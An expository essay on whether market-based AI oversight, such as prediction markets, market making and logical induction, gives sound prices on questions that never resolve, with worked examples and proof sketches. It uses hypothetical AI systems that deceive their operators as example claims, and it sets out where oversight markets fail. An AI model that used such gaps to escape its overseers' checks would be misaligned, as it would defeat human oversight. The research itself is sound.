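# Whether market-based AI oversight converges when questions never resolve

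## Questions that are never settled, and what convergence means for them

Proposals for market-based oversight would judge the work of AI systems by letting people or programs bet on claims about it. They borrow from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay according to how an event turns out. AI safety researchers are interested because much of what AI systems now produce is hard for people to check, and a market might combine many partial views into one number. But an ordinary prediction market pays its traders when an event settles the question, and for many oversight questions no such event ever happens.

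Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system for a ten-year research programme to make the system's successors safe. Waiting will not settle whether the plan is safe to follow in the long run. If the laboratory rejects the plan, nobody learns what following it would have done, and if it follows the plan for ten years without incident, the harm may still come later. Experiments cannot fully settle the question either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that researchers need to know whether a deployed model acts against its developers' intentions, but cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious damage in order to find out. They therefore use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and must judge how much these reveal.

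Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats it as a problem of unequal information, in which an evaluator must score answers from a model that may know more than the evaluator does.

In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than to attack, so the judge can rule well on a problem they could not have solved.

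*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) derives market making from debate. The method trains one model to predict what a person will finally believe and another to find arguments that shift that prediction. The exchange runs until the predictions stop changing.

In a trader ensemble, many programs trade shares in claims without needing a human audience. Each program has its own betting rule, and the price serves as their joint estimate. The best-known example is logical induction, in which programs trade on mathematical sentences while a theorem prover gradually settles some of them.

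### How a market turns bets into a probability

A YES share pays $1 if a claim is true, and a NO share pays $1 if it is false. Resolution is the event that settles the claim and triggers the payment. If YES trades at $0.70, a trader who puts the chance at 80 percent expects 80 cents from a 70-cent share and buys, while a trader who puts it at 60 percent sells. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, describe the resulting price as roughly a running consensus forecast, which is why people read $0.70 as 70 percent. This reading assumes that traders care only about their expected winnings and are paid soon enough that lost interest doesn't matter.

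Buying NO amounts to selling YES. On Polymarket, a large online exchange, anyone can exchange $1 for one YES share and one NO share, or exchange a pair for $1. A trader with no shares who thinks YES is overpriced at 0.70 can create a pair and sell the YES share, which leaves a NO share at a net cost of 30 cents. Creating and redeeming pairs also keeps the sum of the two prices at 1. If the prices added up to 1.05, someone would create pairs and sell both shares for a profit of 5 cents. If they added up to 0.95, someone would buy both shares and redeem them. These trades don't depend on resolution, so the prices sum to 1 even on a question that never resolves. However, this doesn't determine what either price should be, since prices of 0.10 and 0.90 also sum to 1.

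Exchanges need a willing partner for every trade, and on obscure questions there may be none. Many markets therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out the design that became standard. Anyone may change the current probability. At resolution, a trader who moved the probability of the actual outcome from *old* to *new* earns b × ln(*new*/*old*), which is a loss if the move went the wrong way. The operator chooses the number b, and a larger b makes the price harder to move. Chen and Pennock give the same rule in terms of shares. With y YES shares and n NO shares outstanding, the program keeps a running total

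C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price of YES is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A new market on the laboratory's plan has b = 10 and opens at 0.50. A trader who believes the plan is safe with probability 0.70 buys until the price reaches 0.70. This takes 8.47 shares and costs $5.11, or about 60 cents a share, since the price rises as she buys. She gains $3.36 if the market resolves YES and loses $5.11 if it resolves NO. Given her belief, her expected profit is 82 cents. It would be 61 cents if she stopped at 0.60 and 54 cents if she continued to 0.80, so a trader who bets once does best by moving the price to the probability she believes. The operator funds this incentive, but never loses more than b × ln 2, which is $6.93 here.

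Her incentive depends on the market resolving. If it never does, the shares pay nothing and she can only sell them. If she sells them straight back to the program, she recovers her $5.11. If someone else first pushes the price to 0.80, she sells for $6.11 and makes a dollar, whether or not the plan is safe.

### Five ways for a question to stay open

The forecasting column *Mantic Monday* lists some questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether AI will be misaligned, and notes that some are long-term, some conditional and some hard to resolve. Unsettled questions fall into five kinds. Distinguishing them helps because a change that might fix a market on one kind won't help with another.

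Some questions can be settled by measurement, but too late to pay anyone who bets on them today, such as whether the sea in 2200 will be more than a metre above its present level. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest reports that nobody can check, and counts such forecasts among the cases where the usual payment on outcomes breaks down.

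Events can prove some claims but never refute them, and can refute others but never prove them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, give the examples "Bob will die" and "Bob is immortal". Bob's death would prove the first and refute the second, but his survival, however long, can't refute the first or prove the second. A market can still handle both claims. A share in "Bob will die" pays a dollar when he dies, and a share in "Bob is immortal" can pay a dollar immediately, on condition that the holder returns it if Bob dies.

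That trick fails for claims that no finite number of checks can settle, such as "there is a date after which this AI system will never again deceive its operators." A decade without deception would not prove this claim, because deception could return, and a relapse would not refute it, because the date could still come later. A market also cannot simply pay out on the checks made so far. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why with an example from arithmetic. The claim that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number is false, but 1,000 passes if you check only the numbers up to 1,000, and a million passes if you check only up to a million. A contract tied to such checks would favour the false claim at every date.

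Other questions stay open however long anyone waits, because the answer is a matter of judgment or depends on a cause that nobody can observe. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) use the running example of which of two AI models is better at a given task. They point out that no outside event settles this, so somebody has to build a test and accept the result. Hidden causes raise a related problem. In Lehmann's example, an expert advises a government on a policy, and the government sees the results of the option it chose but almost never learns what the alternative would have led to.

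The last kind of unsettled question is a conditional question whose condition fails. For example, traders might bet on whether an outside audit in 2030 will find a serious fault if the laboratory follows the plan. In Hanson's design, they swap shares that pay if the plan goes ahead and the audit finds a fault for shares that pay if the plan goes ahead and the audit finds none. Both are worthless if the laboratory drops the plan. This is awkward for oversight because a laboratory that acts on market prices will drop the plans traders distrust most, so those plans are never tested. Bets on catastrophe have a similar condition, since traders can collect only if they survive. Lehmann observes that an adviser who is paid after the quarter ends has every reason to put the firm's risk of bankruptcy at zero.

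The laboratory's plan falls into several of these categories. Whether it is "safe in the long run" concerns the distant future, requires judgment, and depends on a choice the laboratory may not make. Rewording can move a question from one category to another, as the 2030 audit does, but the audit is then a proxy for long-run safety, and someone has to judge how good a proxy it is.

Commercial exchanges mostly avoid questions that are hard to settle and list others instead. In *What Prediction Markets Can See*, Adegbenro (2026) studied 6,047 contracts about Africa and Latin America on Polymarket and Kalshi, and rated their subjects from 0 to 4 for how easily a platform could word and settle them. Sports averaged 3.99 and elections 3.98, against 0.67 for security and conflict. Between January 2022 and November 2025, platforms listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations football tournament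 and 4 directly on the civil war in Sudan. It is less certain whether ease of settlement drives the choice. In a separate test on 131 civic events, the effect was in the expected direction but missed the thresholds Adegbenro had set in advance, and some hard-to-settle contracts on Venezuela attracted very heavy trading. Still, the good record of prediction markets comes overwhelmingly from questions that somebody expected to be settled, so it is weak evidence about a market on the research plan.

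### Stillness, agreement and truth

People say a market "converges" when its price stops moving, when its traders come to agree, or when its price approaches the truth. These tend to happen together when questions resolve often, so the ambiguity does little harm in ordinary markets. On open questions, one can happen without the others. Convergence, in the narrow sense, means only that the price of a claim settles towards a fixed value. Soundness means this value reflects the truth, or at least the best available evidence.

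In Hanson's account, a market reaches equilibrium when nobody wants to change the estimate again until new information arrives, because each further change can mean taking on more risk. Traders can reach that point while still disagreeing. For example, suppose two traders have $100 each, one believes a claim is 90 percent likely to be true and the other 50 percent, and both bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a common model of cautious betting. The price settles at 0.70, halfway between their beliefs. If the claim proves true, the more confident trader ends with $128.57 and the other with $71.43. If they hold the same beliefs about the next claim, its price will settle near 0.76, because the trader who gave the true outcome a higher probability now has more money and so more influence on the price. If the first claim never resolves, their wealth and the price stay the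 same, and the price reflects only their two opinions and how much money each started with.

Agreement among traders is a more demanding form of convergence, but it does not guarantee a sound estimate either. Hanson cites theorems showing that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions and keep announcing their estimates to one another must end up with the same estimate, though he adds that real conversations fall well short of this. That estimate is only as good as the evidence they share. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until the work of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein in 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues cite this episode and worry that alignment research has no equally safe way to discover a shared mistake. Paying people to agree can make matters worse. In Lehmann's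 example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture, but earns money only when other people give the same label, does better to write "lynx" because others are more likely to choose it.

A real experiment resembles the research plan case. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten AI safety researchers rate AI-written research proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, a rater's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside the pair 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the figure was 68 percent among raters who reported strong confidence, but 49 percent when raters at every level of confidence were counted, so discussion alone did not improve agreement. Agreement among experienced people may well be the best evidence available, but the study cannot show that they are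 right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were good.

It is also harder to check whether a price is sound than whether it has stopped moving. A single price of 0.70 is compatible with either answer, so the usual check is to collect many claims priced at 0.70 and see whether about seven in ten came true. This can't be done for questions that never resolve. A sound price may also keep moving, since it should change whenever good evidence arrives. This matters for market making, which stops when the predictions no longer change. A commenter on Hubinger's proposal noted that a person who no longer changes their mind may still have the wrong answer.

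According to the theory of logical induction, prices can converge even if a question is never resolved, because a price that wavered forever would let some trader make unlimited profits at limited risk. On another view, a judge is just a trader rich enough to buy every share at its final value, so less authoritative judges might steer a price in the same way with less force. Economists who study speculation reply that an unresolved price is a resale price, which may include a premium for the chance of selling to somebody more optimistic. Designers of new mechanisms think a market can create payoffs without resolving the question, for instance by paying early traders according to a later trader's report or evidence that the traders themselves submit.

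## The view that prices can settle without an answer

The best formal argument that a price can settle on a question nobody ever answers comes from mathematics. Someone who knows every line of a computer program may still not know what it will print, because working it out would take too long. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain of that digit, because both follow from the same axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a weaker standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats probabilities as prices and requires only that no efficient trading program can make unlimited gains from them at limited risk. It proves that if prices meet this standard, the price of every sentence converges, even if the sentence can never be proved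 or refuted.

### A market run alongside a theorem prover

The market lists every sentence of a formal language. A separate program, the deductive process, publishes proved sentences day by day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, its list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, with a proof of at most n characters. A sentence comes closest to resolving when the process publishes it or its negation. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms of this kind leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable, so the process never settles them.

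To value shares before a proof arrives, the theory uses "worlds", each of which marks every sentence true or false. On day n, a world is consistent if it marks everything on the published list true and follows the logical rules for "and", "or" and "not". This test is weak enough that a consistent world can mark both "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" as true, until the prover publishes something that rules it out. As the list grows, more worlds are ruled out. If the axioms settle a sentence, all the remaining worlds eventually mark it the same way. Otherwise, there will always be some that mark it true and some that mark it false.

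A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day, using all prices up to and including that day's. Its net worth in a given world is its cash plus $1 for every share it holds whose sentence is true there, minus $1 for every such share it has sold without owning. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds consistent on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

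Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5. By day 1,000 it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and it gains another 50 cents every day. The trader exploits the market, so these prices violate the criterion.

A trader can also gain on sentences that never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences that can't be proved individually, although the prover can show that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the prover publishes "one or the other", the twenty shares are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with that proof, so the trader has gained at least $5.

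### Prices that leave nothing to gain

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets this criterion. In the simplest case, with one trader, the algorithm can use the trader's rule to compute what it would order at any set of prices. Suppose we adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, and stopping at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader places no orders, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, neither of which can make money in any world. For instance, if the trader's rule is to order 10 × (0.70 − price) shares of a sentence, the price is 0.70.

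The algorithm finds such prices by brute force, trying one set of fractions after another until the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most $1.

The algorithm handles all traders at once by merging them into a pool. It takes a list that contains every efficient program and runs copies of each program with budgets of $1, $2, and so on. It shrinks any order that could take a copy's losses past its budget in some consistent world. The copy of program k with budget b enters the pool with weight 2^(−k−b), so all the copies together can never lose more than $2. If one program could make unlimited gains, the pool could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited and the other copies can lose only $2. But the algorithm sets prices so that the pool never gains more than $1, and therefore no program on the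 list exploits the market.

### Why every price converges

Suppose the price of some sentence keeps falling to 0.40 or below and then rising to 0.60 or above, forever. A trader could buy one share whenever it holds none and the price is 0.40 or less, and sell that share once the price is 0.60 or more.

1. The first purchase costs at most 40 cents. If the sentence is false, the trader is down 40 cents, and it will never be in a worse position than this.
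2. The sale brings in at least 60 cents, so a full cycle leaves at least 20 cents in cash.
3. After two cycles the trader has at least 40 cents of profit, enough to pay for the next share. From then on it risks none of its original money.
4. After N cycles it has at least 0.20 × N dollars. That is $20 after 100 cycles and $200 after 1,000, with no upper limit.

The trader's gains grow without limit while its losses stay bounded, so it exploits the market. In a market that meets the criterion, the price therefore cannot keep swinging like this forever.

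The same argument works for any two levels. A price that stays between 0 and 1 and never settles must keep falling below some level a and rising above some higher level b. A trader built for that pair of levels earns b − a on each cycle with at most a at risk. It doesn't have to predict when the next swing will come, because the two levels are written into the program and it can simply wait. Since the criterion rules out every such trader, the price converges. At no point does anyone redeem a share, so the proof works equally well for true, false and undecidable sentences. (Mathematicians prove the convergence of bounded martingales, whose expected change is always zero, by counting swings in much the same way.)

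However, the trader in this sketch buys a whole share at 0.40 and nothing at 0.4001, which breaks the theory's rule that every trader's orders must change continuously with the price. The rule exists because prices depend on orders and orders depend on prices. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence that refers to itself, "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 0.50, the sentence is true and traders should buy. If the price is 0.50 or more, it is false and they should sell. When traders switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50, no price balances their orders. If their orders instead shrink gradually to nothing as the price approaches 0.50 from either side, they balance at 0.50. Brouwer's theorem also requires this continuity.

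The full proof therefore uses a trader that buys and sells gradually. For the swing between 0.40 and 0.60, it starts buying when the price falls below 0.45 and holds a full share by 0.40. It starts selling when the price rises above 0.55 and has sold everything by 0.60. Because it never buys above 0.45 or sells below 0.55, each full cycle still earns at least 10 cents, with at most 45 cents at risk.

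The trader also never holds more than one share. Without that cap, a trader might buy 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. It would profit on every completed cycle, but the third purchase would cost $400 and its earlier profits would total only $22, so it would lose $378 if the sentence is false. The potential loss in the next cycle would be about ten times larger. Because its possible losses would have no limit, it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

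### The limit for a sentence nobody can settle

The price of an undecidable sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A sentence's limiting price is above 0 if the axioms do not refute it, and below 1 if they do not prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

To prove the first half of the theorem, suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence sank towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. However many shares it bought this way, they would cost less than $1 in total. Since the prover never refutes the sentence, there is always a consistent world in which it is true and a thousand shares are worth $1,000. The trader's possible gains have no limit, so the market would violate the criterion. The proof of the second half uses a similar trader that sells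 where this one buys.

A further theorem bounds a sentence's limiting price according to how simple the sentence is. Let κ be the length in bits of the shortest computer program that writes the sentence out, and let C be a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. If the axioms do not refute the sentence, its limiting price is at least C × 2^(−κ), and if they do not prove it, its limiting price is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ). For a sentence with a 20-bit program, the lower bound is C divided by about a million, and for a 40-bit program it is C divided by about a trillion. The theorem gives no value for C, so for sentences the axioms neither prove nor refute, it rules out little in practice beyond limiting prices of exactly 0 or 1.

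Simplicity has a larger effect on the prices of long series of claims. Suppose a market lists "the first n audits of this system all find nothing" for every n, and nothing rules out a clean record. If traders treated each audit as a separate coin toss, the price for 50 clean audits would be less than one in a quadrillion, and the price would keep shrinking as n grew. In a logical inductor, meaning any market that meets the criterion, the limiting prices of all these claims stay above one fixed positive number, however large n becomes. This happens because an unbroken record is a simple pattern, so some of the money in the market stays bet on it.

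Between these bounds, the limit depends on which traders the market contains and how much weight each one has. The construction allows traders to be listed in any order and more than once. For an undecidable sentence, the first ten places could all go to the same trader, which buys the sentence whenever its price is below 90 cents and buys more as the price falls. All the other traders would follow from place eleven. Because the weights halve with each place, the most those other traders could lose in total is less than a fifth of a cent.

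Now suppose the price settled at 0.80. The first program would keep buying every day, and the others would have to supply the shares. They lose 20 cents on each share in the worlds where the sentence is true, so they could supply only about a hundredth of a share before reaching their limits. The price therefore cannot settle there, or at any other level below 0.90. If the first ten places went to a program that sells above 10 cents, the price would settle at 0.10 or lower. Both lists contain every efficient program, so both markets meet the criterion. (The argument needs a finer price search than the one described above, with errors that add up to well under a cent, but nothing in the theory prevents that.)

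The claim that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction is an undecidable sentence. Nearly all mathematicians believe it, but Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. A logical inductor eventually prices every limited version of the claim, such as "there is no contradiction with a proof of under a trillion symbols", near 1. Yet the price of the general claim stays below 1 forever, and with an unlucky list of traders it could settle at 0.10, so convergence does not guarantee soundness.

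A better algorithm would not remove the problem entirely. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable method can approach beliefs that meet three conditions together: a general claim's price rises towards 1 as more of its instances prove true, the beliefs avoid unjustified certainty, and they satisfy a weak form of logical consistency. For such claims, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead have traders bet through a verification game.

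The theory guarantees a kind of soundness when answers eventually arrive. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, and each day the market lists a new claim that the program's next output will be one of these. The price of the nth claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if checking the claim by running the program would take centuries, because a trader can profit from the pattern in the claims already proved.

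Other theorems concern calibration, the match between prices and how often claims come true, and all of them assume that the prover eventually settles every claim in the series. Even then, long runs of related answers can make good prices look biased. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, claims come in ever larger batches, and a single unpredictable digit decides each batch. Pricing each claim at 0.50 is reasonable, but it looks terrible after a billion claims in a row have come true. To guarantee that average bias shrinks to zero in cases like this, they require that a fast program can work out the earlier answers before the market has to price the next claim. An oversight market could meet that condition on questions such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, but not on whether a ten-year research plan is safe.

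### From paper gains to cash

The framework isn't limited to mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the announced facts could come from a webcam instead of a theorem prover, and an oversight market could use test results and audit reports. These facts would constrain the prices of open claims that are logically connected to them. If everyone accepts that a safe plan must pass the 2030 audit, then "the plan is safe" cannot settle at a higher price than "the plan passes". If the plan failed the audit, the price of "the plan is safe" would go to zero. If it passed, the upper limit on that price would rise to 1, and the price could settle anywhere below it.

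The theory is harder to apply to a cash market, because it counts gains that no exchange would pay. The trader used to prove non-dogmatism ends up with a thousand shares that are worth a fortune in some imaginable world. On a real exchange, if the claim never resolved, the trader could make money only by selling those shares to someone else. So nothing in the theory stops the price of an unanswerable claim from falling to zero on such an exchange, and the simplicity bound fails for the same reason. The profit on the two linked sentences would also be unrealized unless the exchange redeemed the two shares together, as Polymarket does with a YES and NO pair.

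The convergence proof is in a stronger position because its trader buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60, so its profit is in cash and doesn't depend on which world is real. But in Hanson's market maker, the operator loses nothing when a price rises and falls back, so the trader's 20 cents come from the people who pushed the price back and forth. They will stop when they run out of money or learn better, but the swings can continue if new people keep arriving with money and opinions of their own.

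The theory also leaves out the interest a trader gives up while holding a position. If ten years pass between the purchase and the sale, the 40 cents would have earned 19 cents in a savings account at 4 percent, which is almost as much as the trade's profit. Slow swings on an open question could therefore last indefinitely without offering anyone a good trade.

The limiting prices are those the market would reach if it could run for ever. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post on a research forum, proves that a market which used these prices every day would violate the criterion. This result also depends on paper gains.

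The proof uses an infinite string of bits that the axioms leave undecided. The first bit has 2 possible values, the first two have 4, and the first ten have 1,024, and exactly one possibility in each set is right. If prices never change, the prices of the 1,024 possibilities must add up to $1, because otherwise a trader could profit from the difference every day. So at least one of them costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar.

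Suppose a trader spends $1 on one possibility, sells it the next day for the same dollar, buys the next one on the list, and continues through longer and longer strings. It can never be down more than $1. When it holds the cheap ten-bit string, it has at least 1,024 shares, worth at least $1,024 if that string is right. With twenty bits, the shares would be worth more than $1 million. The trader's possible gains have no limit, so it exploits any market whose prices stay fixed.

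The post concludes that the criterion may be too strong, because it restricts how prices move toward the limit instead of describing a good limit. It suggests ignoring gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero, or requiring a trader's worth to grow steadily, since this trader is down $1 most of the time and its worth only occasionally jumps.

A researcher who had worked on the theory replied that the result was puzzling but far from damning. One might want prices to move towards a state of maximal knowledge, and logical inductors reflect that idea in another way, by coming to trust their later prices over their earlier ones. The researcher also recalled unpublished work on a looser criterion that unchanging prices can meet. Any pricing method that met the looser criterion for every possible stream of proofs would apparently meet the original one too, so little would change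 in practice.

For oversight, the reply seems right. The trader's fortune exists only on paper, in a world where each new bit is the one the market priced as less likely, and the convergence theorem still holds. But the result is a reason not to treat "no trader can exploit this market" as a guarantee that its final prices are good.

### How long convergence takes

The theory gives no useful deadline for prices to settle. The weights in the pool imply a limit on how much any one program can gain, which for program k with budget b is 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If the swing trader is twentieth on the list and has a budget of $1, its limit is about $6.3 million. At a gain of 20 cents a cycle, the trader would reach that limit only after the price had swung between 0.40 and 0.60 some 31 million times. With the same budget, a trader further down the list would have a higher limit, so the price could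 swing many more times.

A better design could improve on these figures, but no design can provide a general timetable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computer program can take an arbitrary sentence and give a date by which its price will stay above, say, 0.99 if the sentence is provable. With such a program, anyone could find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses its deadline for 0.99 or for some level closer to 1. The search would eventually find a proof if the sentence is provable, and otherwise the price would eventually miss a deadline, because an unprovable sentence has a limiting price below 1. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in this way.

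Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same theory, that how their algorithm revises prices is not very transparent. Looking inside the market would therefore do little to help an overseer tell whether a price had settled.

The criterion also doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day. If someone set every price to zero on day 23 and restored them on day 24, the market would still be a logical inductor, because it would lose only a finite amount from one day of bad prices. But a laboratory deciding whether to follow a research plan has to act on the price it sees on the day it decides.

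## Betting on claims that no finite check can decide

In logical induction, only proofs tie a price to the truth, so the price of an undecidable sentence can settle at almost any value. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose having the two sides of each bet play a short game about the claim, which ends in a fact that anyone can check. The market can then pay out based on that fact even when no amount of evidence would decide the claim itself, although this works less often than their main theorem suggests.

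### Levels of claims

Logicians sort claims by how the phrases "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. The bottom level contains facts that anyone can check at a fixed time, such as whether Bob is alive on a given day. "Someone will die" is one level up, because it means there is a person and there is a day on which that person is dead. Two "there is" phrases in a row count as one, since a single search through pairs of people and days covers both. Each switch between the two phrases adds a level.

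| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | there is | Someone will die. |
| 1 | for every | Bob is immortal (alive on every day). |
| 2 | there is, for every | Someone is immortal. |
| 2 | for every, there is | Everyone will die. |
| 3 | for every, there is, for every | An AI system's long-run error rate is 1 percent: for every margin, there is a number of tests after which the rate always stays within that margin of 1 percent. |

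Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that many practical questions in statistics are level-three claims of this kind, because they concern the value that experimental results would settle on.

A market can handle level one by paying a dollar on "there is" shares when somebody finds an example, and on "for every" shares in advance, with the dollar returned if somebody finds a counterexample. Someone who buys "Bob is immortal" for 20 cents is up 80 cents while Bob lives. If Bob dies, the buyer returns the dollar and is down 20 cents, so the dollar must still be available then. If the exchange keeps it as security, a holder who is right never gets to spend it and gains only any interest it earns.

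Neither arrangement works for the claim "someone is immortal". One person's death doesn't refute it, because somebody else may live forever, and surviving so far doesn't prove that anyone is immortal.

### Why provisional payments fail

An exchange might instead pay on the evidence so far and keep correcting the payment. On day 100 it would check the first 100 people over the first 100 days, pay $1 if one of them had survived throughout, and take the dollar back later if a larger check failed.

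Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate the flaw with the false claim that some whole number x is at least as large as every whole number y. Their grid has a column for each x and a row for each y, and a square is black if x is at least y. Column x is white above row x, so no column is entirely black. But within the first 100 columns and 100 rows, column 100 is entirely black. The first n columns and n rows include such a column however large n is, so the exchange would pay $1 every day even though the claim is false.

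Checking more rows than columns helps with only some false claims. With 100 columns and 200 rows, the exchange would correctly reject this claim. But it would accept the equally false claim that three times some x is at least as large as every y, because column 100 is black up to row 300, which is past the last row checked.

An exchange could make the same mistake about an AI system that deceives its operators every January. By each February, the record would again contain a date after which the system had not deceived them, so a share in "it will one day stop for good" would pay out for most of every year.

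Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove in Lemma 1.2 of the paper that no payment rule, however clever, works for every claim once the market includes all claims of level four. A payment rule here is a single program that computes a provisional payment for any claim on any day. It may revise the payment forever, as long as the payment approaches $1 if the claim is true and $0 if it is false. The same result holds for rules that score forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer.

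The proof relies on counting levels. "The payment approaches $1" is a level-three claim, because it means that for every margin, there is a day after which the payment always stays within that margin of $1. A working rule would therefore translate every level-four claim into a level-three claim with the same answer, and a theorem that goes back to Tarski rules out any such general translation. The lemma doesn't apply to a single claim, since either "always pay $1" or "always pay nothing" is right for that claim, though possibly nobody knows which.

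The difficulty starts at level two, where every payment rule fails on some claim. For any payment rule, Gödel's technique for self-reference makes it possible to write the claim "the payment on this claim is below 50 cents on infinitely many days". This claim has level two because it means that for every day there is a later day with a payment below 50 cents. If the claim is true, the payment should approach $1, but then it would be below 50 cents on only finitely many days, and the claim would be false. If the claim is false, the payment should approach zero, but then it would be below 50 cents on infinitely many days, and the claim would be true.

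By Shoenfield's limit lemma, a basic result of computability theory (Terwijn, 2002), a program can approach the right answers to a family of yes-or-no questions if and only if the family has both level-two forms. "Bob will die and Carol is immortal" belongs to such a family, but "someone is immortal" in general does not.

### Playing for the dollar

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore make each share the right to play one side of a game, adapted from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, instead of paying directly on whether the claim is true. The holder of YES plays the verifier and the holder of NO plays the falsifier.

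If the claim begins with "there is", the verifier names a finite set of candidates, and the claim narrows to "at least one of these works". If it begins with "for every", the falsifier names a finite set of possible counterexamples, and the claim narrows to "all of these pass". The players continue until the remaining claim can be checked, and the result decides who gets the dollar.

Suppose Ann and Ben play for the claim that some x is at least as large as every y.

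1. Ann buys YES for 30 cents and Ben buys NO for 70 cents. The exchange holds the dollar.
2. The claim begins with "there is", so Ann moves. She names 10, 500 and 1,000,000. Her share now pays if at least one of these three numbers is as large as every y.
3. That claim begins with "for every", so Ben moves. He names 1,000,001.
4. None of Ann's numbers is that large. Ben collects the dollar and makes a profit of 30 cents.

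Ben can win every time by adding 1 to Ann's largest number, so buying NO is profitable at any price below a dollar. Programs that use this strategy will keep buying NO until the price of YES falls to zero. The growing window would have kept the price of YES at a dollar, because Ben can't go above the largest number in the window. The game does better because Ben sees Ann's number before choosing his own and has no upper limit.

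Hintikka's players name one number at a time, but naming a finite set instead lets a player use incomplete knowledge. For instance, an engineer who knows that one of two AI models has a fault, but not which one, can name both. Debate between AI systems is a related game in which a judge's verdict replaces the final check.

In the full market, the players are programs, each with its own money, trading rule and strategy for the game. Every YES share has a matching NO share, so the programs as a group win as many games as they lose. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh conclude that no program can exploit the market. They count only cash as profit, whereas logical induction also counts paper gains.

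They then prove that the price of every claim converges, by the same argument as in logical induction, since a program can profit from endless swings without playing a single game. (It should trade whichever share has the first move, because otherwise an opponent's move could change the share before the program sells it.)

A claim is constructively true if some program can play the verifier and beat every program that plays the falsifier. By a further theorem, on soundness, the price of such a claim tends to $1. If the price kept returning to 90 cents, a program with the winning strategy could keep buying at 90 cents and collecting a dollar. Likewise, the price tends to $0 if the falsifier has a winning program. The term "constructively true" comes from constructivism, a school of mathematics that accepts "there is an x" only from someone who can say how to find x.

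### Opponents who never move

The proof of this soundness theorem has a gap that affects exactly the questions that never resolve. Players may pass for as long as they like, because a winning program may need a long time to compute its next move, but this also lets a losing player avoid defeat by passing forever. Suppose Ann bets that an AI system will one day stop deceiving its operators for good, and she names 1 January 2030 as the date. If she is right, Ben will never find a later deception. But he doesn't have to concede, so he can keep looking forever, and the exchange keeps the dollar. A program that bought many such shares would run out of cash, however good its strategy.

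A small change to the self-referential claim shows that the theorem itself fails without some rule against endless passing. Take the claim "the market price of this claim is below 50 cents on infinitely many days." One side always has a winning program. If the claim is true, the verifier can answer any day the falsifier names by waiting for a later day with a low price. If it is false, the falsifier can name the last day on which the price was low. By the theorem, the price would therefore converge to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false, but either outcome leads to the same contradiction as before. The price can instead settle at, say, 80 cents. The claim is then false and the falsifier can name the right day, but the verifier passes forever and nobody gets paid.

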